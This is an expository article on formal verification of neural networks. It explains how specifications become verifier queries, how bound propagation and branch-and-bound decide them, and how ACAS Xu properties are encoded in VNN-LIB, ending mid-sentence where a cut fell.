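# Formal verification of neural networks: the gap between input-output constraints and real requirements

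## Requirements, specifications and queries

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated set. Programs called verifiers search for these proofs, and they work only with numerical constraints. For example, the input set might be a range of brightness for each pixel of a photograph, and the stated behaviour an inequality between two of the network's outputs. The people who want the system describe their requirements in terms of roads, runways and patients, so the value of a proof to them depends on how well the constraints capture those requirements.

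A car must stop at a stop sign. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) uses nearly the same requirement as its example of a property that ordinary verifiers cannot handle. In its version, a network receives images from the front camera and issues one of four commands: left, right, accelerate or decelerate. A verifier for this network accepts only conditions on the pixel values and on the outputs. Nobody knows how to write "the image contains a stop sign" as a condition on pixel values. Stopping is also hard to express as a condition on the outputs, because a car stops over several metres of road, while the network only picks a command. An engineer who wants a proof therefore has to verify a different property and hope that the result bears on the original requirement.

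### The network as a function

For a verifier, a network is a function from one list of numbers to another. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines it as a stack of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and passes the results through an activation function; its output list is the next layer's input. The activation function that most verification methods assume is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

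ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the network's weights and constants, and after that the function the network computes no longer changes.

One of Bollig's examples is small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a middle layer of three ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂)

output = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

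Whatever the sign of x₂, the difference h₂ − h₃ equals x₂. The output is therefore max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. Bollig then keeps the layout but uses less tidy weights (0.33, −0.1, 1.13 and so on). The new network returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9). It seems to approximate the maximum, but that is hard to tell from the weights, and practical networks can have millions of them.

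### From a requirement to a query

A requirement is what people want of a system, stated in terms of the world. A specification is a precise statement meant to capture a requirement, and it can be perfectly precise without containing a single pixel. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a survey from 2018, give one for an automatic emergency braking system. Slightly simplified, it reads:

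G [vehicle moving ⇒ dist(vehicle, obstacle) > Δ]

Here G means "at all times" and Δ is the minimum safe distance. Anyone who could measure distances accurately enough could check the formula, but a verifier cannot take it as input, because the network receives images and the formula is about distances.

What a verifier does take is a query: a network f, a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the standard form:

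for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))

Both conditions are usually linear, meaning they compare weighted sums of the numbers with constants. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) expresses the same thing in terms of sets: for every x in an input set, f(x) must be in an output set.

For Bollig's untidy network, let P be the condition that both inputs lie between 0 and 10, and let Q be the condition that the output is at most 10.1. A true maximum function satisfies Q whenever P holds, because its output is then at most 10. A tester might start with (3, 2) and (4, 9), which pass, and then try three corners of the square, which also pass: (0, 0) gives 0.07, (0, 10) gives 10.042 and (10, 10) gives 9.994. But the remaining corner, (10, 0), gives 10.853, which violates Q.

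### Proved, refuted or unknown

The input (10, 0) is a counterexample because it satisfies P but its output violates Q. A verifier searches for such inputs. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or reports "unknown", often because it ran out of time. A proof covers every point of the square, whereas the five passed tests covered only five. More tests would still have checked only individual points, and the input space of a network is for practical purposes infinite.

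A counterexample is much easier to trust than a proof, since anyone can run the network on it and look at the output. The field's annual competition uses this check to settle disagreements between tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) explains that the organisers usually do not know the right answer to a query in advance, so the tool that claims a violation has to produce a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. Tools earn 10 points for correctly reporting that a property holds or is violated, earn none for "unknown", and lose 150 points for a wrong answer.

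A verifier is sound if whatever it reports as proved is true of the mathematical network. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query it accepts. Many fast verifiers are sound but not complete because they replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute. This can prevent them from proving a true property, but it cannot make them prove a false one. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small network that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For inputs between 0 and 1, the output never exceeds 2, but the approximation it describes gives an upper limit of 3. A verifier with only this limit to go on would have to answer "unknown" if asked whether the output stays below 2.5, although it does.

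A verification method can be sound on paper while the program that implements it has bugs. To look for such bugs, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks in which they planted 206 counterexamples. The training rewarded wrong answers at the planted points and right answers at the inputs that an adversarial attack (an automatic search for inputs that fool a network) kept finding. Zhou and colleagues then removed every planted point that a stronger attack could still find. In every remaining case, attack-based testing finds no counterexample but the property is false, so a sound verifier must never report it as proved. The benchmark exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A reported proof therefore depends on the verifier's code being correct, even for a leading tool like α,β-CROWN, which went on to win the 2026 competition.

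### Local and global properties

The property that researchers most often put to verifiers is local robustness. Choose one input x₀, say a photograph that the network correctly labels as a stop sign, and a small distance ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

for all x, if ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, then fₛ(x) > fⱼ(x) for every label j other than s

where s is the stop-sign label and fⱼ(x) is the network's score for label j. The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ stands for the largest change in any single pixel, so the condition on the left admits every image in which no pixel differs from the photograph by more than ε. The condition on the right keeps "stop sign" in first place. This fits the query form exactly, and it needs no definition of a stop sign, only one picture and its label. *The CAISAR Platform*, a 2025 paper on a specification and verification tool, gives much the same explanation for the field's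 concentration on robustness: *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes it as a property that stays well defined where a statement of the network's actual function is impractical or impossible to write.

A proof of local robustness concerns one photograph and its near neighbours. A global property has to hold over the whole input domain. Global robustness, for instance, compares all pairs of inputs:

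for all x and x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f gives x and x′ the same label

No classifier that uses more than one label can give the same label to every pair of nearby inputs. If it labels some images "stop sign" and others "no sign", it has to switch somewhere in between, and two inputs on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together. Researchers therefore weaken the requirement. One version applies only to inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. Athavale and colleagues found even this too strict for networks that seemed intuitively secure, and proposed that two nearby inputs need to get the same label only when the network is confident about both. Their proposal is meant for systems in which a person reviews the low-confidence cases anyway.

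Seshia and colleagues remarked that properties of pairs of inputs are in theory not much harder to verify than properties of single inputs. In practice, the difference has been larger. According to Athavale and colleagues, tools for local robustness scale to thousands of neurons, while the best earlier verifier for confidence-based global robustness, which compares pairs of inputs, stopped at 15 ReLU units. Their own tool handles wide networks with 500 units, or networks with six layers of 50. This is a large advance, but these networks are still small compared with those that process camera images.

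Seshia and colleagues surveyed the properties that people had wanted of deep networks, and robustness is only one of them. The table gives the main classes. The examples follow the survey, except the last, which is Bollig's.

| Class of property | Example | What one must examine to catch a violation |
|---|---|---|
| System-level specification | A moving vehicle keeps a minimum distance from obstacles | A run of the whole vehicle in its surroundings |
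| Local robustness | Small changes to one photograph leave its label alone | One input |
| Other input-output relations | Inputs in one region lead to outputs in another | One input |
| Semantic invariance | A car detector's answer stays the same when the car moves within the image | Two inputs |
| Monotonicity | A higher income, all else equal, never turns an approved loan into a refusal | Two inputs |
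| Fairness between groups | The probability of a loan does not depend on a sensitive attribute | Statistics over a population |
| Distributional assumptions | The network meets only inputs like those in its training data | Statistics over the inputs |
| Temporal specification | A variable that reaches a critical threshold soon falls back below it | A sequence of inputs and outputs |

The survey also covers criteria for how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network, and specifications for the training algorithm itself.

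Only the one-input rows fit the standard query as it stands. The two-input rows fit if we treat two copies of the network as one larger network. The statistical rows need probabilities, which the query form cannot express. The system-level specification in the top row, which comes closest to the stop sign, needs a description of the vehicle and the road as well as the network. Seshia and colleagues think that engineers can usually say precisely what a whole vehicle should do, and that the hard part is saying what a perception network inside it should do.

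### From the proof back to the car

Suppose the engineer settles for local robustness, collects photographs of stop signs, and proves the property for each one. The proven properties can still differ from the requirement at four steps.

The choice of the input set comes first. The engineer cares about every view of a stop sign that the car will meet, but the proofs cover only small boxes of inputs around some photographs. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that usually nobody has a mathematical definition of the inputs a network will meet in operation, so regions around known examples are used instead. A sign half hidden by a branch lies outside all the boxes unless someone photographed one like it. Global properties have input sets that are too broad. They include pixel grids that no camera would produce, and Xie and colleagues observe that counterexamples among such inputs are often of little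 use.

Errors can also enter when someone writes the query. In the original version of VNN-LIB, the standard text format for queries, a robustness property that fits in a one-line formula takes a couple of thousand lines for a small image network. The writer must also state the negation of the desired property, because the file describes the counterexamples to look for. If the writer makes a mistake here, the verifier may give a valid proof of the wrong statement. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) has since given the format an exact grammar and meaning, but a file can still express a property that its writer did not intend.

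The third step links the network to the rest of the system. Other code resizes and normalises the camera image before it reaches the network, and more code turns the network's scores into a brake command. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term embedding gap for the distance between meaningful quantities in the problem and the network's input and output vectors. Their example is an input that can only be "yes" or "no", encoded as 0.0 for "yes" and 1.0 for "no". The easy way to write this in a query is to let the number range from 0 to 1, but the verifier then also has to consider values such as 0.97, which have no meaning in the problem. On the output side, proving that small changes in the pixels don't change the label doesn't prove that the car brakes in time.

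Last, most verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds after each operation, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. This is the implementation gap. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) presents ways to mislead every sound verifier known to the researchers by exploiting the difference between the full-precision model and the deployed one. The competition has a milder form of this problem. In 2026, some counterexamples could satisfy the output condition only to within 0.0001 when the organisers ran the network. Under the rules, such answers earn full points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues chose a single software version so that everyone gets the same verdict on these borderline inputs, but they concede that a different implementation might give another verdict.

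## How a verifier decides a query

Verifiers need numerical constraints because they prove properties by computing bounds on the values in a network. A verifier starts with the ranges of the inputs and works through the network until it has bounds on the output. If those bounds are too loose to settle the query, the verifier splits the problem into cases and tries again on each one. Most current tools do this with some combination of interval bounds, linear bounds and a search method called branch and bound.

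A network with one input and three ReLU units is enough to show how they work:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

The task is to prove that f(x) ≤ 1.5 for every x between −2 and 2. The graph of f shows that this is true, because f is 0 up to x = −1, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0, falls back to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Nobody can graph a function with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to get the answer by arithmetic on the formula.

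### Interval bounds

The cheapest method follows the range of each number through the network, one operation at a time.

| Term | Range before the ReLU | Range after the ReLU | Range of the whole term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 1) | −1 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| −2 ReLU(x) | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −4 to 0 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | −3 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The upper ends add up to 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 and the lower ends to 0 − 4 + 0 = −4, so f(x) lies between −4 and 4. This is true, but it doesn't prove that f(x) is at most 1.5.

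The bound is loose because the method treats the three terms as unrelated. ReLU(x + 1) is 3 only when x = 2, while −2 ReLU(x) is 0 only when x is 0 or less, so no x satisfies both conditions. In a deep network the error tends to grow from layer to layer, since each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Intervals are still worth computing because they take little computation and the next method requires them.

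### Linear bounds

A tighter method keeps x in the calculation. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of the ReLU then has a bend in it, and three straight lines enclose it in a triangle. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, take these lines from an earlier verifier called Planet:

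ReLU(z) ≥ 0

ReLU(z) ≥ z

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last line joins the two ends of the graph. If z can't be negative, ReLU(z) is z, and if z can't be positive, it is 0, so neither case needs an approximation.

To bound f from above, we need upper lines for the two terms with positive weights. The interval table supplies l and u:

ReLU(x + 1) ≤ 3(x + 1 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75x + 1.5

ReLU(x − 1) ≤ 1(x − 1 + 3)/(1 + 3) = 0.25x + 0.5

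Together they give

f(x) ≤ x + 2 − 2 ReLU(x)

The remaining term has a negative weight, so it needs a lower line. With ReLU(x) ≥ 0 the bound is x + 2, which reaches 4 at x = 2. With ReLU(x) ≥ x the bound is 2 − x, which reaches 4 at x = −2. Neither line improves on the intervals by itself. But both bounds hold at every x, so f(x) can't exceed the smaller of them, and the smaller one is largest at x = 0, where both equal 2. We can get the same result from a single line by averaging the two lower lines, which gives ReLU(x) ≥ 0.5x:

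f(x) ≤ x + 2 − 2(0.5x) = 2

Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line here, but only 0.5 brings the bound down to 2. The choice of slopes matters a lot, and α,β-CROWN tunes its bounds by gradient ascent, as Ladner and colleagues describe. In deeper networks, such tools replace the ReLUs with these lines layer by layer until the output bound depends only on the inputs.

The limit has dropped from 4 to 2, but that is still above 1.5, so the query remains open.

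### Branch and bound

Now split the input range at x = 0 and repeat the calculation on each half.

For x between −2 and 0, the number x + 1 lies between −1 and 1, x lies between −2 and 0, and x − 1 lies between −3 and −1. The last two are never positive, so their ReLUs are exactly 0. Only ReLU(x + 1) needs a line:

f(x) ≤ 1(x + 1 + 1)/(1 + 1) − 0 + 0 = 0.5x + 1 ≤ 1

For x between 0 and 2, the number x + 1 lies between 1 and 3 and x lies between 0 and 2. Neither is ever negative, so their ReLUs leave them unchanged. Only x − 1, which lies between −1 and 1, needs a line:

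f(x) ≤ (x + 1) − 2x + 1(x − 1 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 1 − 0.5x ≤ 1

In both halves f(x) is at most 1, which proves the query. The bound is also exact, since f(0) = 1.

The proof depends on recomputing the intervals after the split. With the old upper lines, the left half would give x + 2 and the right half 2 − x, and both still reach 2 at x = 0. Recomputing every interval in a large network takes a lot of computation, and Bunel and colleagues found that refreshing only some of the layers is sometimes enough. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team describes a newer step that tightens the inner bounds after each split and cuts away parts of a case that can't contain a counterexample. The team reports that this more than halved both the problem size and the running time on one group of problems from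 control theory.

With looser bounds, a verifier has to check more cases. Intervals alone would also prove the example, but only after repeated halving had produced five pieces, one from −2 to 0 and four of length 0.5 between 0 and 2.

The general procedure, branch and bound, keeps a list of open cases. It takes one, splits it, and computes a bound for each part. It drops the parts where the bound proves the property and returns the rest to the list. The verifier also evaluates the network at points likely to violate the property, because any violation ends the search. For example, if the query had been f(x) ≤ 0.9, evaluating f at x = 0 would have refuted it.

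A split can divide either the input range or the behaviour of a ReLU, with one case where the ReLU's input is negative and another where it is positive. In the example the two kinds of split are the same, because the middle ReLU switches at x = 0, but in a deep network they differ. Splitting the input range works well when there are few inputs, because smaller ranges tighten the bounds in every layer. With many inputs, halving the range of one usually changes the bounds little, so tools for image networks mostly split on ReLUs.

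### The number of cases

A ReLU is either off, and outputs 0, or on, and outputs its input. Once a case fixes every ReLU as on or off, the network is linear on that case, and linear programming can find its exact maximum. This is why branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. The three units in the example have 8, of which only 4 occur for some range of x. A network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

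Theory suggests that no method avoids this growth on every query. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) claims that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input to a given ReLU network satisfies a list of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. NP-complete means that anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, here by running the network, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many in scheduling and logic. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves an NP-complete problem quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

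The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, is to choose true or false for each of a set of variables so that every clause in a list holds. A clause is a statement such as "A or B or not C". Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and 1 − C for "not C". If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three parts of a clause, one ReLU unit can check it:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

Each clause gives 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 if all are false. The results for all n clauses add up to n exactly when the puzzle is solved. A verifier that quickly decided whether some input makes the output equal to n would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

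This leaves a gap, because a network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude these values by adding a unit that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and requiring its output to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = 0.5 both terms are 0, so the constraint still allows 0.5. Sälzer and Lange found and repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), so the result still holds.

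Their repair is to guess which ReLUs are on instead of guessing an input. This leaves a linear program, which is quick to solve. Verification is therefore quick when the number of ReLUs is fixed, however many inputs the network has. Limiting the depth or the number of inputs doesn't make the problem easy. Sälzer and Lange proved that it stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for deep networks that are only four units wide, with four inputs between 0 and 1.

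NP-completeness describes the worst case, and actual queries are often much easier. Katz and colleagues tested their program on networks with 300 ReLUs for aircraft collision avoidance. They proved one property on 41 networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours and about 37,000 splits per network, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ cases. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the state of all the others. On four more networks, the program ran out of time on the same property. It's hard to know in advance which queries will time out.

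### Search with SMT solvers and sets

Reluplex, a verifier that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows them to take values that don't satisfy the ReLU function.

In one example, a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and Reluplex searches for an x between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0. Reluplex raises the output to 0.5 and, to keep the sum correct, also raises the outgoing variable of ReLU(x) to 0.5. The incoming variable is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 too. This makes x equal to 0.5 and satisfies all the constraints, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting any ReLU into two cases. In the experiments, it split a ReLU only after five attempts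 to repair it.

Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. Such solvers combine a logic engine, which chooses the cases, with a numerical solver, which checks whether the constraints of a case can hold together. When they can't, the SMT solver identifies which choices caused the conflict. Katz and colleagues give the example of a search that is eight splits deep when it finds a contradiction that already held after the fifth, so the solver can undo the last three splits at once. NeuralSAT, a current tool, also records the conflicting choices as a new logical rule so that it does not try the same combination again.

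General-purpose SMT solvers perform worse because they lack this special treatment of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues tried four of them on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. Two solvers settled none, and the other two settled two each. Reluplex settled all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex, like the scheme above, is a form of branch and bound, though it chooses splits differently and uses a looser relaxation than the triangle.

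Other tools compute a set that contains every possible output and compare it with the condition. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. In the example, a zonotope method can replace ReLU(x) by 0.5x + 0.5 + 0.5e, where e varies between −1 and 1. The other two ReLUs get similar expressions, with slopes 0.75 and 0.25. The x terms cancel because 0.75 − 2(0.5) + 0.25 = 0, and the output set runs from −1.5 to 2. The upper limit is the same as with linear bounds, so this method also has to split.

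The tools nnenum and NNV use star sets, which allow linear constraints on the multipliers, so a tool can cut a set exactly where a ReLU switches. Cutting the example at −1, 0 and 1 gives four pieces, whose outputs together fill exactly the range from 0 to 1. With exact sets, NNV can also return all counterexamples instead of only one. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially, as the number of cases does in branch and bound.

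### What the computation requires of a specification

All these methods start from an input set and compute limits on weighted sums over it. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that the input set is bounded, that the largest value of any linear function on it is easy to find, and that the output condition consists of finitely many linear inequalities.

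A box, in which every input has its own range, meets the condition on inputs with very little computation. A weighted sum over a box is largest when each input with a positive weight is at the upper end of its range and each input with a negative weight is at the lower end. Splitting a box in half gives two boxes, so the same rule works at every later step. Some more complicated sets are nearly as easy to handle. Dvijotham and colleagues allow, for instance, all images that differ from a given photograph in at most k pixels, each by at most ε. The maximum then comes from changing the k pixels with the largest weights, though the choice can differ when some pixels are too close to the end of the pixel range to change by the full ε.

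If we replace the box with the set of all photographs that contain a stop sign, the verifier would have to find the photograph in this set with the largest weighted sum of pixels to bound a single unit in the first layer. It can't begin that search without a description of the set in terms of pixels, however small the network is.

A single linear inequality on the output takes little extra computation to check. The verifier adds one more weighted sum to the end of the network and bounds it like any other. Several inequalities joined by "and" also take little computation, because the verifier can prove them one by one. Local robustness for a classifier with 100 labels consists of 99 such inequalities.

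Properties that contain "or" are harder to verify because their parts can't always be proved separately. Suppose a network has the outputs y₁ = x and y₂ = −x, and the property is "y₁ ≥ 0 or y₂ ≥ 0". The property holds for every x, but neither half holds for every x. Bunel and colleagues rewrite such a property as max(y₁, y₂) ≥ 0. A ReLU network can compute a maximum, as the first of Bollig's small networks does. In this way, any combination of "and" and "or" over linear inequalities becomes a few extra layers with one output, a form that *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) also assumes. But the verifier may have to split each ReLU that these layers add.

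Writing out all the alternatives can be worse. Each of the competition's queries is a list of cases joined by "or", and each case is a list of inequalities joined by "and". A condition that combines ten independent two-way choices has 1,024 (2¹⁰) cases in this form. An "or" on the input side also multiplies the work, since two separate input boxes generally need two proofs.

More input dimensions increase the computation in two ways. Halving each side of a box once gives 32 boxes for 5 inputs, but for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image, the number of boxes has 925 digits. Splitting on ReLUs avoids this, but more inputs also make the first intervals wider. If every input can move by 0.01 in either direction and every weight has size 0.1, a weighted sum of 5 inputs has a range 0.01 wide, and a sum of 3,072 inputs has one about 6 wide. Weights tend to be smaller in wide layers, which reduces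 the effect, but wider ranges generally leave more ReLUs undecided. Both effects depend on how many inputs the query allows to vary. Ladner and colleagues list some image networks with up to 68 million parameters whose queries vary only five inputs.

### Nonlinear conditions

Many requirements involve products, squares or probabilities, which a linear inequality can't express. A verifier can still handle some of these conditions by enclosing them in simpler shapes, much as it encloses the bent graph of a ReLU between straight lines. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) does this for any condition that an efficient procedure can enclose in a convex set, meaning a set without dents or holes. Convex optimisation algorithms can then find the worst case over that set efficiently.

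One of their examples is a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum with friction. Its inputs are the horizontal position w, the height h and the angular velocity ω, and its outputs are the same three quantities a moment later. The energy of a pendulum with mass m and length l is

E = mgh + ½ml²ω²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Friction can only reduce the energy, so the specification says that the predicted state must not have more energy than the current one. The squares are the difficulty. If ω lies between −1 and 2, a straight line gives the upper bound ω² ≤ ω + 2. This is exact at both ends, but at ω = 0.5 it gives 2.5 where the true value is 0.25. The largest error of such a line grows with the square of the width of the range. Qin and colleagues combine bounds of this sort with a further constraint that ties all the products together, known as a semidefinite constraint.

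Qin and colleagues tested two other specifications on image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they wanted the network to confuse only similar categories, such as a truck with a ship but not with a frog. They assigned a distance to each pair of labels and required the expected distance from the true label to stay below 0.23. The label probabilities depend on exponentials of the network's outputs, so they allow each exponential to take any value between its curve and a straight line. The other specification applies to a system that reads two handwritten digits and adds them, and it limits the expected error of the sum to 1.

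The relaxation is incomplete, so it can fail to prove a property that holds. To measure how much this matters, Qin and colleagues compared the share of test examples for which they had a proof with the share for which an attack found no counterexample. The difference is the share left undecided. For the label distances, it stayed below 0.9% for pixel changes of up to 6/255. For the digit sums, it was below 1.5% at 2/255 but about 13% at 6/255, and they suspect that products of probabilities loosen the bounds. For the pendulum, they compared the proofs with a check of about 239,000 points on a fine grid. At a perturbation radius of 0.02, the grid check found no violation for 73.98% of the test points, and the relaxation proved 70.00%. At a radius of 0.06, the gap was 22.05 percentage points. The relaxation ran about ten times as fast as the grid check, which would quickly become impractical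 with more than three inputs.

Even when a verifier can prove a property for only some test points, the proportion it proves can reveal a difference between models that test accuracy does not. Qin and colleagues trained two pendulum models with similar test accuracy, but at a radius of 0.06 they could prove the energy condition for 64.16% of test points with one model and 34.53% with the other. When both models predicted 200 steps ahead, the one with more proofs followed the true motion much more closely and came to rest, while the other kept swinging. The model with more proofs had been trained with a penalty for violating the energy law, so its higher proof rate is unsurprising, and the comparison covers only one pair of networks.

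Tools have since made nonlinear conditions easier to use. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows nonlinear operations in a query. α,β-CROWN can split on general nonlinear functions as well as ReLUs, and this splitting can reduce the errors of the enclosing lines.

All these experiments still used small boxes around test examples as input sets, because there was no definition of all reasonable inputs. The method also needs a formula for the condition, like the one for the pendulum's energy, before it can enclose the condition in a convex set.

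## Writing requirements about measured quantities as queries

When a network's inputs are measurements rather than pixels, each input has a name and a unit, so an engineer can turn a phrase like "directly ahead" into a range of angles. The best-known examples are the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on them in 2017, and the annual competition still uses them.

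### From one sentence to fourteen lines

ACAS Xu has 45 networks. Each takes five numbers that describe an encounter between the system's own aircraft and another one, the intruder, and outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which network the system runs.

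Ten properties come with these networks. Property 3 requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the own aircraft, the network does not advise clear of conflict. Katz and colleagues gave this sentence a numerical form by choosing a range for each input:

| Input | Meaning | Range in Property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians |
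| ψ | Heading of the intruder, measured from the own heading | 3.10 to π radians |
| v_own | Own speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | 960 to 1,200 feet per second |

The query needs different numbers because the networks work with rescaled inputs. The own speed can lie between 100 and 1,200 feet per second, and the rescaling subtracts the midpoint of this range, 650, and divides by its width, 1,100:

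(980 − 650)/1,100 = 0.3

(1,200 − 650)/1,100 = 0.5

The other inputs have their own constants. In VNN-LIB 1, X_0 to X_4 stand for the inputs in the order of the table, Y_0 for the score of clear of conflict, and Y_1 to Y_4 for the other scores. Each comparison sign comes before the two numbers it compares. After ten lines that declare these variables, the query reads:

```
(assert (>= X_0 -0.303531156))
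(assert (<= X_0 -0.298552812))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.009549297))
(assert (<= X_1 0.009549297))
(assert (>= X_2 0.493380324))
(assert (<= X_2 0.5))
(assert (>= X_3 0.3))
(assert (<= X_3 0.5))
(assert (>= X_4 0.3))
(assert (<= X_4 0.5))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

The last four lines state the opposite of what the engineer wants. Property 3 requires at least one other advisory to score lower than clear of conflict, so these lines require clear of conflict to score no higher than any other advisory. If no input satisfies all fourteen lines, the property holds for every encounter in the ranges. Any input that does satisfy them is a counterexample.

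The file does not record units. If a writer forgot to rescale and entered 980 for X_3, the query would describe an aircraft flying at more than a million feet per second. It would still be valid, and a verifier would process it without a warning.

Katz and colleagues proved Property 3 on 42 of the 45 networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu queries, because four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. The earliest runs on these properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per query, and three tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting, settled 92. For networks of this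 size with five inputs, computing time is no longer the main difficulty.

Measured inputs also make the 47 counterexamples easy to interpret. Undoing the rescaling turns each one into a distance, two angles and two speeds, so an engineer can judge whether the advisory was really wrong in that encounter.

### What the ranges leave out

The English sentence applies to every intruder that is directly ahead and approaching, but the query covers only about one in 5,000 of the combinations of distance and speeds that the networks accept. In the query, the two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so at a distance of 1,800 feet they are less than a second from meeting. The sentence also applies to an intruder ten seconds away, when a turn would help much more, but that distance is outside the query's ranges.

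The range for ψ also leaves out half of the nearly head-on encounters. An intruder flying in exactly the opposite direction has a relative heading of π, or about 3.14. A slight turn one way changes the heading to 3.12, which is inside the range, but a slight turn the other way wraps it around to −3.12, which is outside. A single range containing both values would also contain every heading in between, so covering both sides requires a second query.

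Altitude causes another mismatch. The three networks that Katz and colleagues left out are for encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least another 60 seconds. "Clear of conflict" may well be the right advice then, even if the intruder is straight ahead, but the English sentence makes no exception for this case. An engineer who checked the sentence as written on all 45 networks would have to decide whether a violation on one of these three meant that the network was wrong or that the sentence was incomplete.

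The output condition is also weak because it only rules out "clear of conflict". A network that always turned towards the intruder could satisfy it.

Wider ranges would bring the query closer to the sentence, but the sentence doesn't specify how close an approaching intruder must be to require a turn. At 50,000 feet, it may not require one yet. Somebody has to choose the distance, based on how aircraft fly and how much warning they need. Property 3 avoids this choice by using only ranges in which the right answer is obvious.

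### The limits of VNN-LIB 1

Suppose that "moving towards" means that the distance between the aircraft is shrinking. We can then write the condition exactly:

v_own cos θ − v_int cos(ψ − θ) > 0

The left side is the speed at which the gap closes. VNN-LIB 1 has no trigonometric functions, so a query can't include this formula. The writer has to pick ranges in which the condition always holds, as Katz and colleagues did, and leave out all the other encounters that satisfy it.

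Even without the cosines, the formula would need rewriting, because a VNN-LIB file only has variables for the numbers that enter and leave the network. Speeds in feet per second are not among them. Rescaling a single input by hand is easy, but Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, show how the task grows when inputs mix several quantities. In their example, a network receives the sum and the difference of two quantities a₀ and a₁:

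x₀ = a₀ + a₁, x₁ = a₀ − a₁

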